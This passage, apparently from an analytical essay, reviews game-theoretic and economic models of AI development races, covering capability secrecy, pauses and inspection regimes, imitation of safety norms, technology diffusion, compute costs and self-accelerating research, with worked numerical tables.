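
Armstrong and colleagues found that their race was safest when no team knew any capability, even its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which appeared in a journal issue in 2024, kept most of that model but dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Instead, each of two states wins with probability

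1/(1 + exp(−m × its advantage in score))

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If m is zero, the race is a coin toss. If m is very large, even a tiny advantage guarantees victory. Decisiveness is low when success depends on luck or on a search through many unproven ideas. It is high when everybody knows what to build, as when a new technology is a better version of an existing one.

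Suppose two states know that they are level. Each wins half the time, so an extra unit of safety is worth 0.5 to it. But that unit also lowers its chance of winning by m/4, and losing costs it e × s, where e is enmity and s is the safety level they have both chosen. The two effects balance at

s = 2/(m × e), or 1 if that is greater than 1.

The next table uses this formula and the corresponding equations for unequal states, with e = 0.8. The last column has the same gap, G = 0.4, as the earlier example of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

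| Decisiveness, m | Chance that a 0.2 advantage in score wins | Chance of disaster, states level | Chance of disaster, G = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 62% | 0% | 6% |
| 5 | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 88% | 75% | 56% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The bottom row shows Armstrong and colleagues' model. The chance of disaster in the last column is higher at m = 10 than in the bottom row because the follower, which takes fewer precautions than the leader, still wins about a fifth of the time.

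As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger comes mainly from nearly level states when capabilities are public, and from weak states when they are private. Nearly level states become much more careful as decisiveness falls, because cutting corners no longer gains them much. Weak states respond more slowly. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, with a maximum capability (µ) of 1.44 and e = 0.9, private information is more dangerous when m is below about 6, and public information is more dangerous above that. Even then the difference can be small, since the chance of disaster in this example approaches just under 50% in both cases as m grows without limit.

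The earlier finding still holds in part, since states that know nothing about capabilities are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. But once a state knows its own capability, as any real developer roughly does, learning its rival's makes the race safer unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues had studied only the most decisive race possible.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities helps early on and that secrecy is safer near the end. That policy would be hard to follow in AI, because after a developer has published its scores for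 years, its rivals will know roughly where it stands even if it stops.

The paper's historical cases fit the theory only loosely. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a race with a wide gap and private information. But states in their model know the true odds of facing a strong rival, while the Air Force badly overestimated Soviet strength, partly because Soviet leaders had exaggerated it. South Africa fits better, because it secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 without prompting a race with its rivals.

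A losing developer's hidden systems can also be dangerous, for instance when both states run risky tests. An extension of the model therefore lets the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster. Each state then bears the burden of its own precautions, but both benefit from them. If both states' precautions count equally and e = 0.8, states that know nothing about capabilities choose up to 40% less safety than in the original model.

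As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, states can't use what they see of a rival to improve their own technology.

### When news of a stop arrives late

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Progress at the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

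To find how far such firms will go, Fudenberg and Koh imagine a firm that always assumes its rival is about to stop. It continues as long as advancing alone would raise its profit by enough to justify the risk. Suppose a year of its own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50%, a year of its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25%, and the disaster rate starts at 5% a year and doubles annually. This firm stops after 3.3 years, when the disaster rate reaches 50%. It is too optimistic, because its rival is also advancing, which cancels half the gain. Two firms with a binding agreement would stop a year earlier, at a disaster rate of 25%.

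If real firms can immediately see each other stop, they never go further than the imaginary firm. A firm that stops at 3.3 years knows that its rival will notice. The rival then faces a frozen competitor, so it has no reason to continue either. The forecast that a rival will stay frozen is wrong while both firms are racing, but it becomes correct once one of them has visibly stopped.

This reasoning is weaker when a firm takes time to find out that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground until then, and the danger continues in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with the same effects on profit, a discount rate of 10% a year and a constant disaster rate of 100% a year. That disaster rate is so high that both firms would be better off stopping at once. Measured in years of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.2. Stopping first is worth 10 if the rival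 notices immediately, 9.1 if it takes a month on average, and 4.7 if it takes a year. At an average delay of 15 years, stopping first is worth no more than racing. With longer delays, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

The limit is as long as fifteen years only because racing is so dangerous in this example. With a disaster rate of 60% a year, it would be seven years. Even when news travels fast enough to rule out endless racing, both firms may wait too long to stop, because each would rather stop second. Fudenberg and Koh show that if news is fast enough, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

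Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can do harm. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational and a 92% chance that it will race whatever happens. In the first example, with the 100% disaster rate, the firms can still agree to stop on the same date if the average delay is more than about 2.3 years. With a shorter delay, each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped, so the agreement fails. Stopping first, in the hope that a rational rival will follow, is worthwhile only if the delay is below about seven months. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

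### A lead built before deployment

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the frontier is ahead of that research. The firms can avoid all risk by "pacing", which means developing no faster than safety research.

In the version where models stay hidden until deployment, a firm that cheats can race unseen for the whole lag of L months and gain a lead of L × (1 − g). With g = 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. The rival can respond by racing too, but it never catches up because both firms have the same top speed. A longer lag therefore increases the reward for cheating and delays the punishment.

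Pacing can last only up to a certain lag, which depends on how dangerous racing is. The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's condition to illustrative firms with g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 10%. Each firm's year of full-speed progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 45%. The disaster rate is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety.

| Disaster rate a year | Longest lag at which both firms can keep pacing |
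|---|---|
| 2% | None, they race even without a lag |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 46 months |
| 25% or more | Any |

Hidden capability matters most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is slight, firms race even when they can see each other's capabilities, and if it is great enough, neither wants to race even in secret. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

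Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR reveal their internal progress. METR's first report on internal models covered February and March 2026 and came out on 19 May. Regular reports with a similar delay would be barely fast enough for the firms in the 3% row, and they would have to describe each company's capabilities in enough detail for rivals to notice a sudden acceleration.

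Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models includes copying. This omission matters most here, because the reward for cheating is a lasting lead. If rivals could copy an AI model once its developer deployed it, the lead would start to shrink that day. At the 13.3% a month used in earlier examples, half of it would be gone after about five months. Cheating would then become worthwhile only at a longer lag, unless the cheater never released its best model to customers.

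### Checking for secret progress

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* includes both copying and hidden progress. Two countries agree to pause capability research for 36 months while they continue safety research. If the follower secretly broke the agreement, it would close the gap while the leader remained paused. The leader would have to detect the violation and restart before the follower caught up, so its response window is the follower's catch-up time minus any time needed to restart.

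At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, the catch-up time in Gan's main calibration. It shrinks even if both countries comply and the gap stays the same, because each country's computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause has four times as many chips as one that starts on the first day, and catches up in 8.6 months.

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances without being caught in time. A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6, so a country that discovers a breach would rather resume racing and get 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheater in time with probability *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*). Cheating is no better than complying if *p* is at least 32%.

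Suppose inspections would expose a secret programme at an average rate of *q* times a month. The chance of catching it within a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−qw), which reaches 32% when

q = 0.383/w

The required q is 0.383 divided by the length of the window in months. A 12-month window therefore needs a q of 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. Inspection at rate q lowers each country's payoff by 27q. Before that loss, complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, so the agreement is worthwhile only if q is below 1.5/27, or 0.056. This requires a window longer than about 6.9 months.

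| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After month 18.9, inspectors cost more than the two countries gain from pausing. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China pausing for five years from 2035, more than three times as long as 18.9 months.

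A follower that depends on copying is easier to deter, because it takes longer to catch up with a paused leader. Gan keeps the six-month lag but varies how much of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. At 81%, the figure in the main example, the agreement works until month 18.9. At 61% it works until month 8, and at 41% only until month 2.5. A follower that copies nothing catches up in six months, so the agreement can't begin. A modeller who left out copying but kept the measured lag would wrongly conclude that such an agreement was impossible.

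The window shrinks because computing power grows, but the date the agreement ends depends on assumed numbers, including the lag, the catch-up time, the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth of computing power. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If the leader needs two months to restart, the agreement ends at month 10.9. Gan also gave the follower a fixed 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. If that time shrinks too, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the agreement ends at month 12.4.

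The disaster probabilities matter as much. Gan used 10% if both countries comply and 40% if both race, but in the underlying scenario a race carries an 80% risk. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection deters it from cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly and the leader's threat to restart more believable, so the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

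Gan also assumes that the treaty's inspectors never raise a false alarm and that inspections cost only money. A government might worry more about what inspectors could learn. If checking a training run exposed the methods behind it, inspections would speed up diffusion. A treaty would need inspections that reveal how much computing power a country is using and how capable its systems are, without revealing how those systems work.

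### Copying only what a leader reveals

In Gan's model, the follower copies from the leader's true frontier, even if the leader's best model is hidden. But distillation and published research give access only to what the leader has released. Suppose the leader releases each model three months after finishing it, while the follower releases its own at once. With the figures from the earlier gap equation, the follower trails the leader's released model by 29.4 units, or six months. The leader advances 4.9 units a month, so its hidden model is another 14.7 units ahead, and the true gap is 44.1 units, or nine months.

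If the leader stops research but goes on releasing the models it has finished, the follower catches up after 15 months. It has as much to copy as before for the first three months, then takes the usual 12 to close the gap. If the leader also stops releasing models, the follower needs 12 months to match the last public one. It must then cover the remaining 14.7 units through its own research at 1 unit a month, so it catches up after about 27 months. Theft, departing employees and hints from published results would shorten this.

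A model of AI competition can leave out hidden capability if it is used only to work out how a lead changes when every developer's research speed is given and its AI systems are public. It can leave out copying if the contest will end before followers can reproduce anything, as in a race decided within weeks. A model used to judge a pause, a treaty or a decision to withhold an AI system needs to include both, because copying affects how long the leader can safely wait, and secrecy determines how much of that time passes before the leader knows it must act.

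## What do models of imitation in a population add?

In most of the models so far, a few developers each work out their best choice from what they know. Evolutionary game theory instead models a larger group whose members follow habits. Occasionally, a member compares its results with another's and may adopt the other's habit.

Biologists have used this approach to explain conflict between animals, and social scientists have used it to explain cooperation between people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that it could also help us understand groups of AI agents. A central idea of the approach is that a habit's success depends on how common it is. In the two-company game, for example, a fast company earns 85.1 against a careful rival but only 47.6 against another fast one.

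### The copying rule

In the usual version, a developer picks another at random and copies its conduct with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β × difference in payoff))

The difference is the other developer's payoff minus its own, and β measures how strongly payoffs guide the decision to copy. With β = 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, and one that earns 30 more with a probability of 95%. It also mistakenly copies one that earns 10 less with a probability of 27%. If β is zero, payoffs don't matter and the probability of copying is always 50%.

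Modellers also let developers occasionally switch to a different kind of conduct at random, so that kinds that have died out can return. They then calculate the share of time each kind prevails in the long run.

### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses this rule in a race model that several later studies extend. Two developers from a population of 100 race to complete *W* steps. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, at a cost of 1, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. The two share revenue of 4 a round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability *d* of losing everything it has earned in a disaster. If it skips them half the time, the probability is half as large.

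Some developers are always careful and some always fast. Others start carefully and then repeat whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

With W = 100, the prize is worth 100 a round, so revenue hardly matters. If the prize per round is one unit and s = 1.5, two careful developers get 0.5 each. A fast developer facing a careful one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 1.5 a round, or 1.5(1 − d) after allowing for the risk of disaster. The careful one gets nothing. Two fast developers get 0.75(1 − d) each.

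Developers as a group are better off careful if 0.5 is greater than 0.75(1 − d), which means a disaster risk above 33%. Imitation follows a different test. In a large population, the conduct that tends to take over is the one that earns more when half the developers follow each. Careful developers then average 0.25 and fast ones 1.125(1 − d), so careful conduct spreads only if the risk is above 78%. For any speed, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s):

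| Speed gained by skipping precautions | Developers jointly better off careful above | Careful conduct spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 73% |
| 50% | 33% | 78% |
| 100% | 50% | 83% |

At a risk of 60% and a speed gain of 50%, developers would get 0.5 each if all were careful, but they all end up being fast and get 0.3 each. The range of conditions that leads to this worse outcome grows when each race has more than two developers, because a single fast developer is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones.

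In a long race, the problem can reverse, and developers can be too careful. With W = 1,000,000, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so nearly all of developers' earnings come from revenue during the race. Suppose that half the time, customers find out that a fast developer has skipped precautions and refuse its product for that round. Two careful developers then earn 1 a round each, and two fast ones earn 1.5(1 − d). When a careful developer faces a fast one, the careful one earns 1.8, because it often has the market to itself, and the fast one earns 1.2(1 − d). In an evenly mixed population, careful developers do better whatever the risk d, even though developers would jointly earn more by being fast if the risk is below 33%. Han and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

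That advice depends on their measure of welfare, which is the developers' average payoff. They found that their main results for short races also hold when a disaster hurts everyone in the race, but the measure still leaves out people outside it. If a disaster also harmed the public, society would prefer care at a lower risk than the table's middle column shows, perhaps much lower.

The model also ties speed to skipping precautions, so catching fast developers both slows the race and makes it safer. Gan treats speed and precautions separately. The White House's September 2026 Accord on Super Intelligence provides for safety audits but leaves companies free to go as fast as they like. In Gan's model, such audits don't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

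### Unequal developers

In Han and colleagues' population, any two developers may meet. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead arranged developers in networks, where each races against and copies only its neighbours. The results barely changed on a grid where everyone has four neighbours, but they changed a lot in "scale-free" networks, where most developers have few links and a few hubs have very many. In short races on these networks, fast conduct became much less common, including in the range where imitation had favoured it against the developers' joint interest.

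Hubs matter because a developer's success in these simulations is its total score across all its races. A hub is in more races than its neighbours, so it scores higher and they tend to copy it. A careful hub then races careful rivals and scores well, while a fast hub soon faces fast ones.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently careful, starting with the best-connected ones, or hubs. In short races, making the hubs careful sharply reduced fast conduct among the other developers. In long races, making only the largest hub careful was usually enough to make all 1,000 developers careful, even where they would have earned more by taking risks.

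These results nearly vanish if each developer's total is divided by its number of races. Hubs are influential in the model because they are big, whether or not their conduct earns more per race. That may be realistic, since small companies look to large ones. But the leading American AI companies all compete directly with one another, so they more closely resemble the original population, where everyone meets. The network results seem more relevant to the many smaller companies around them.

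### Do developers imitate or plan?

In all these models, developers copy only each other's conduct, and skipping precautions always brings the same gain in speed. A developer 20 steps behind a rival must do 20 steps of work to catch up, however much the rival has published. The models therefore show how a norm might spread through an industry, but like the standard race models, they assume that designs stay secret.

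Stafford and Trager object that Han and colleagues' approach leaves out strategic choice and assumes that a kind of natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. In Stafford and Trager's own model, every deployment carries some risk and failures hurt rivals too. The objection is partly unfair, because developers in Han and colleagues' model change their conduct rather than die out, and some of them respond to their opponents. But no developer deciding whether to slow down considers what its rivals would do next, which is the main question in a pause or a treaty.

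The copying rule also uses expected payoffs, which already include the risk of disaster, whereas a real imitator sees results. At a disaster risk of 60%, a fast developer facing a careful one expects 0.6 a round, but the 40% that avoid disaster get 1.5. Anyone who looked only at the survivors would greatly overestimate the payoff from speed. Fast conduct could therefore spread at higher risks than the formulas suggest, and learning from failure does not help if the first failure is a catastrophe for everyone.

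There is some evidence that people respond to each other's conduct in roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the best predictor of whether a player would speed was what the opponent had just done. If a player was level with the opponent and had just been careful, the opponent's speeding raised the player's odds of speeding next by 80 to 90%. Neither players' general attitudes to risk nor an increase in the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% predicted their choices. The result about opponents, like the one about falling behind, came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating.

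The researchers also fitted an evolutionary model to the players' choices. It reproduced the broad pattern across three levels of risk, which is not a demanding test, but the best fit had a β of only 0.01. At that value, a company earning 5.4 copies one earning 85.1 with a probability of 69%. At the researchers' reference β of 2, it would be practically certain to copy. Real players were therefore much less predictable than the theory usually assumes.

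Language models don't share a single strategy in this race. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven of them, and models that sped about equally often still responded differently to risk, opponents and falling behind. Some could state the rules but lost track of the state of the game, so it is unclear how much of their play was strategic.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues for evolutionary models designed specifically for AI. It notes that many severe AI risks, unlike those from nuclear weapons, may fall first on a system's own developers and users, and it raises the question of how public scandals change what developers do. Population models are well suited to such questions because they can represent many companies whose habits change gradually. They are poorly suited to predicting the behaviour of three leading companies that watch each other closely and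 employ people to anticipate what the others will do.

### Technology spreading through a population

Models in which many firms copy technology come from other fields. The simplest was designed for consumers. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Frank Bass modelled when people first buy a new product, and tested the model on sales of eleven kinds of durable goods. As the teaching note *The Bass Model* explains, someone who has not yet adopted the product does so in the next period with probability

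p + qF

where F is the share of eventual adopters who already have it. The coefficient *p* covers influences from outside the group, such as advertising, and *q* measures the influence of earlier adopters. Since only the remaining share, 1 − F, can still adopt,

monthly change in F = (p + qF)(1 − F)

In AI, F could be the share of developers that have mastered a particular technique. Then p represents learning from the original inventor, and q represents learning from other developers that have already copied it.

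If q is zero, the share of developers without the technique shrinks by the same proportion every month. This is how the capability gap, G, closes in the gap equation when the leader has stopped and the follower does no research of its own, with p in place of the diffusion rate, δ. If q is large, adoption starts slowly and then accelerates:

| Months after the invention | Share with the technique, p = 13.3%, q = 0 | Share with the technique, p = 2%, q = 30% |
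|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 9% |
| 6 | 55% | 27% |
| 12 | 80% | 74% |
| 18 | 91% | 95% |

In these illustrative cases, better security at the inventor delays the spread of a technique much more when everyone learns from the inventor than when developers learn mostly from each other. Halving p lengthens the time until half the developers have the technique from 5.2 months to 10.4 in the first case, but only from 8.9 months to 11.2 in the second. The spread of DeepSeek's latent attention to Moonshot, Mistral and Z.ai, and the use of open-weight models as teachers for distillation, suggest that q is well above zero for at least some AI techniques. The gap equation has no q term because it has only one follower.

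The Bass equation has its own limits. A developer either has the technique or doesn't, and nobody invents the next one.

### Firms that invent or copy

Some economic models of growth have many levels of technology and let firms choose how much effort to put into copying. In *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (Lucas and Moll, 2014), people divide their time between producing goods and looking for better ideas. Searchers sometimes meet another person at random. If that person is more productive, the searcher adopts their methods and becomes equally productive.

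Suppose everyone searches equally hard and has α such meetings a year. Take any level of productivity, and let H be the share of people above it. Those below the level move above it when they meet someone who is already there, so

yearly change in H = αH(1 − H)

This is the Bass equation with p = 0 and q = α. Every level of productivity spreads like a product that people can learn about only from its users.

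An economy that grows only by imitation should stop growing once everyone has caught up with the best person. Lucas and Moll avoid this by assuming that however good an idea is, somebody already has a better one. They argue that very rare inventions would produce the same long-run pattern. Their assumption of ever-better ideas may be reasonable for a whole economy, but not for a dozen AI developers, because one of them is at the frontier and has nobody to copy.

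In the main version of Lucas and Moll's model, the least productive people search full-time and the most productive hardly search at all. Everyone searches less than would be best for society, because people ignore the benefit to those who later learn from them. If people can learn only from those not too far above them, the least productive no longer search the most. Lucas and Moll warn that assumptions about diffusion that nobody can test directly may have very different consequences. The same problem arose with the copying laws that gave a paused leader anywhere from 6 to 29 months.

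Other models describe firms instead of people. In *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth* (Perla and Tonetti, 2014), a firm can either produce or give up production to search for a better technology to copy. The least productive firms drive growth because they have the most to gain from searching, and each firm that moves up improves what later searchers can find. *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2021) adds invention as a third choice. Invention widens the productivity gap between the best and worst firms, while copying narrows it but never closes it, because copying is costly.

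That distance may be deliberate. *Catch-up and Fall-back through Innovation and Imitation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2014) assumes that copying becomes more productive the further behind a firm is. Some firms then specialise in invention, while others choose to stay a certain distance behind and copy them. The earlier gap equation shows why a firm could find this attractive. If the leader keeps moving at 4.9 units a month, a follower that halves its own research eventually falls only about three weeks further behind. A follower with a steady lag may therefore not be trying its hardest, and might speed up considerably if it decided to compete for the lead.

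Most of these models have so many firms that no single one affects the others. *Innovation and imitation* (2020) includes versions closer to the AI industry, with a limited number of firms, some of which can leap to the frontier. But growth models generally leave out a decisive prize and the risk of disaster. In these models, a firm loses little when others copy it, whereas a leading AI developer may lose its lead.

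### Letting conduct and technology spread together

None of the AI race models discussed so far lets developers copy both conduct and technology. Gan's version with full publication comes closest, since every company immediately has the others' findings, but its companies choose their speed strategically rather than imitating each other's conduct.

A simple combination is possible with parts from the earlier models. Suppose careful developers advance one step a month and fast ones 1.5, in two-developer races that last 24 months. Copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, so a fast developer's lead over a careful one ends at

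G = 0.5 × (1 − exp(−24δ))/δ

or 12 steps if nobody can copy. Let the fast developer then win with probability *w* = 1/(1 + exp(−0.5G)), the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues used for races that are not completely decisive. The prize is the only reward, and a fast winner loses it in a disaster with probability d. Fast conduct does better in an evenly mixed population, and so tends to spread, if

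d < (2w − 1)/(w + 0.5)

| Diffusion rate, δ | Fast developer's final lead | Its chance of winning | Fast conduct spreads if the disaster risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 steps | Over 99% | 66% |
| 13.3% a month | 3.6 steps | 86% | 53% |
| 25% a month | 2.0 steps | 73% | 37% |
| 50% a month | 1.0 step | 62% | 22% |

The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is informative. When technology spreads quickly, a developer gains less by skipping precautions, so fewer others copy that choice. A model that assumes fixed speed advantages and secret designs would therefore overestimate how readily dangerous conduct spreads.

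This sketch leaves out the safety work that a careful leader could do with a longer lead, which is a reason to prefer slower diffusion. It also assumes that copied technology is harmless, but a careful developer may copy a design that is dangerous because its inventor skipped precautions. In the bottom row, a careful developer facing a fast rival gets about 31% of its progress by copying. If those steps carried the same risk as they did for the fast developer, the threshold would rise only from 22% to 24%, so fast conduct would still spread much less than without copying. However, some of the disasters would happen to developers that had taken every precaution in their own work.

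## When might a lead stop being copied?

In the gap equation, a wider lead gives the follower more to copy. At a diffusion rate of 13.3% a month, a leader moving at any steady speed gets at most about seven and a half months ahead. For a leader to pull away for good, copying has to stop limiting its lead. That might happen if the leader owns an input that rivals can't copy, if its progress speeds up its further progress faster than rivals can copy it, or if it reaches a decisive capability before they do.

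### Compute and falling costs

Compute is the best candidate for an input that rivals can't copy. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. But the cost of reaching any given level of performance keeps falling, so poorer developers can eventually afford it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why falling costs need not close the gap. They combine chip prices and algorithms into one measure, the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training compute. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 to $5. Cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level of performance (the "access effect"), but the same improvements let the richest developers train a better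 model with their existing budget (the "performance effect").

Suppose each doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) adds 10 points to a model's capability. A leader that spends eight times as much as the follower is three doublings, or 30 points, ahead. If better chips and algorithms together double the effective compute a dollar buys every six months, the follower reaches the leader's present level in 18 months, for an eighth of what the leader spent. By then the leader has also gained 30 points, so it is still 30 points ahead.

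If the leader also doubles its budget every year while the follower's stays flat, the gap grows by 10 points a year. Leaders have raised their budgets faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Secret algorithms and custom chips also widen the gap, because the follower misses some of the improvements. A ceiling on useful performance narrows it. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves them.

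The cost of running models, as opposed to training them, has also fallen. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

At that rate, a ninefold shortage of chips, roughly China's position relative to the United States, sets a follower back about ten months. If its models are as efficient as the leader's, it could then do as much work at today's level of quality as the leader can do now. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, considers the threat from open models smaller than it looks, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of quality. Falling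 running costs therefore spread old capabilities quickly without making the follower more competitive at the frontier.

Compute may not protect a lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is at most 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. Rivals can copy algorithms, so a follower that obtained the leader's methods might need only a fairly modest training run to use them.

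But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In the gap equation, a chip shortage would therefore mainly reduce the follower's own research, *a*. It would reduce the diffusion rate, δ, by less, unless copying also takes many experiments.

### Why two measures can disagree about the gap

Whether a compute advantage lasts also depends on how researchers measure capability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer that triples its training budget every year with a developer on a fixed budget. Each year, better chips give both developers about 1.36 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. Effective compute therefore grows 11.4-fold a year for the frontier developer and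 3.8-fold for the other. Because progress in their example follows the logarithm of effective compute, the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at about 55% of the frontier developer's speed.

They apply this to the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. In their example, this length doubles every seven months at the frontier, and both developers start level with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. Their formulas give these results:

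| Years after GPT-4 | Task length, frontier | Task length, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 8 | 1,320 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |

All the columns come from the same trend, which Fogelson and colleagues offer as an illustration, not a forecast. The gap in success on one-hour tasks rises to about 33 percentage points and then shrinks to less than 8. Over the same period, the frontier developer goes from handling tasks three times as long to more than 70 times as long.

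The difference arises because a success rate can't exceed 100%. On any measure with an upper limit, the developer on a fixed budget eventually gets close to the frontier, as long as its effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. For instance, if capability is the logarithm of effective compute, the gap grows by about 1.1 units every year. If capability is the logarithm of that logarithm, the gap levels off at 0.6.

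The appropriate measure depends on what the user needs. An engineer who checks an AI system's work every hour will eventually see little difference between the two developers' models, but one who wants to hand over a year-long project will see a growing difference. In chess, a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so a stronger program adds nothing for somebody who only wants to beat humans, though it still matters in a match against another program. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about financial trading and lawsuits, where a slightly better system can take most of the reward.

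Fogelson and colleagues argue that chip controls merely delay a rival if a capability has an upper limit, but can preserve a lasting gap if it doesn't. Many dangerous capabilities are closer to the first case. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, further improvement may matter much less than how many developers have such a model.

Their growth rates also show how much of today's lag might come from compute alone. Suppose leader and follower share all algorithmic progress and both triple their budgets every year. If the leader has nine times as much compute, the follower's effective compute is about eleven months behind. If the leader has 3.5 times as much, which is Parrack's estimate for individual companies, the follower is about six months behind. Both figures are close to the measured lags, so a follower could stay a steady six months behind only because it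 has fewer chips. This explanation depends on diffusion, since it assumes that the follower gets every new algorithm as soon as the leader does.

### When progress feeds on itself

A leader could use its AI systems to do AI research, which would produce better systems that do research faster still. Suppose that each extra unit of capability makes a developer's own research *f* units a month faster, for leader and follower alike. The leader is ahead by G units, so it gains fG more speed than the follower does. With the figures from the earlier example, where the leader's speed exceeded the follower's own research by 3.9 units a month, the gap equation becomes

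monthly change in G = 3.9 + fG − δG

If f is smaller than δ, the gap settles at 3.9/(δ − f). If f is larger, the gap grows without limit, because each unit of lead adds more to the leader's speed than to the follower's copying. Starting from the usual gap of 29.4 units, with δ at 13.3% a month:

| Feedback, f | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 24 months | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
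| 5% a month | 41 | 45 | 47 |
| 10% a month | 59 | 78 | 119 |
| 20% a month | 138 | 382 | No limit |

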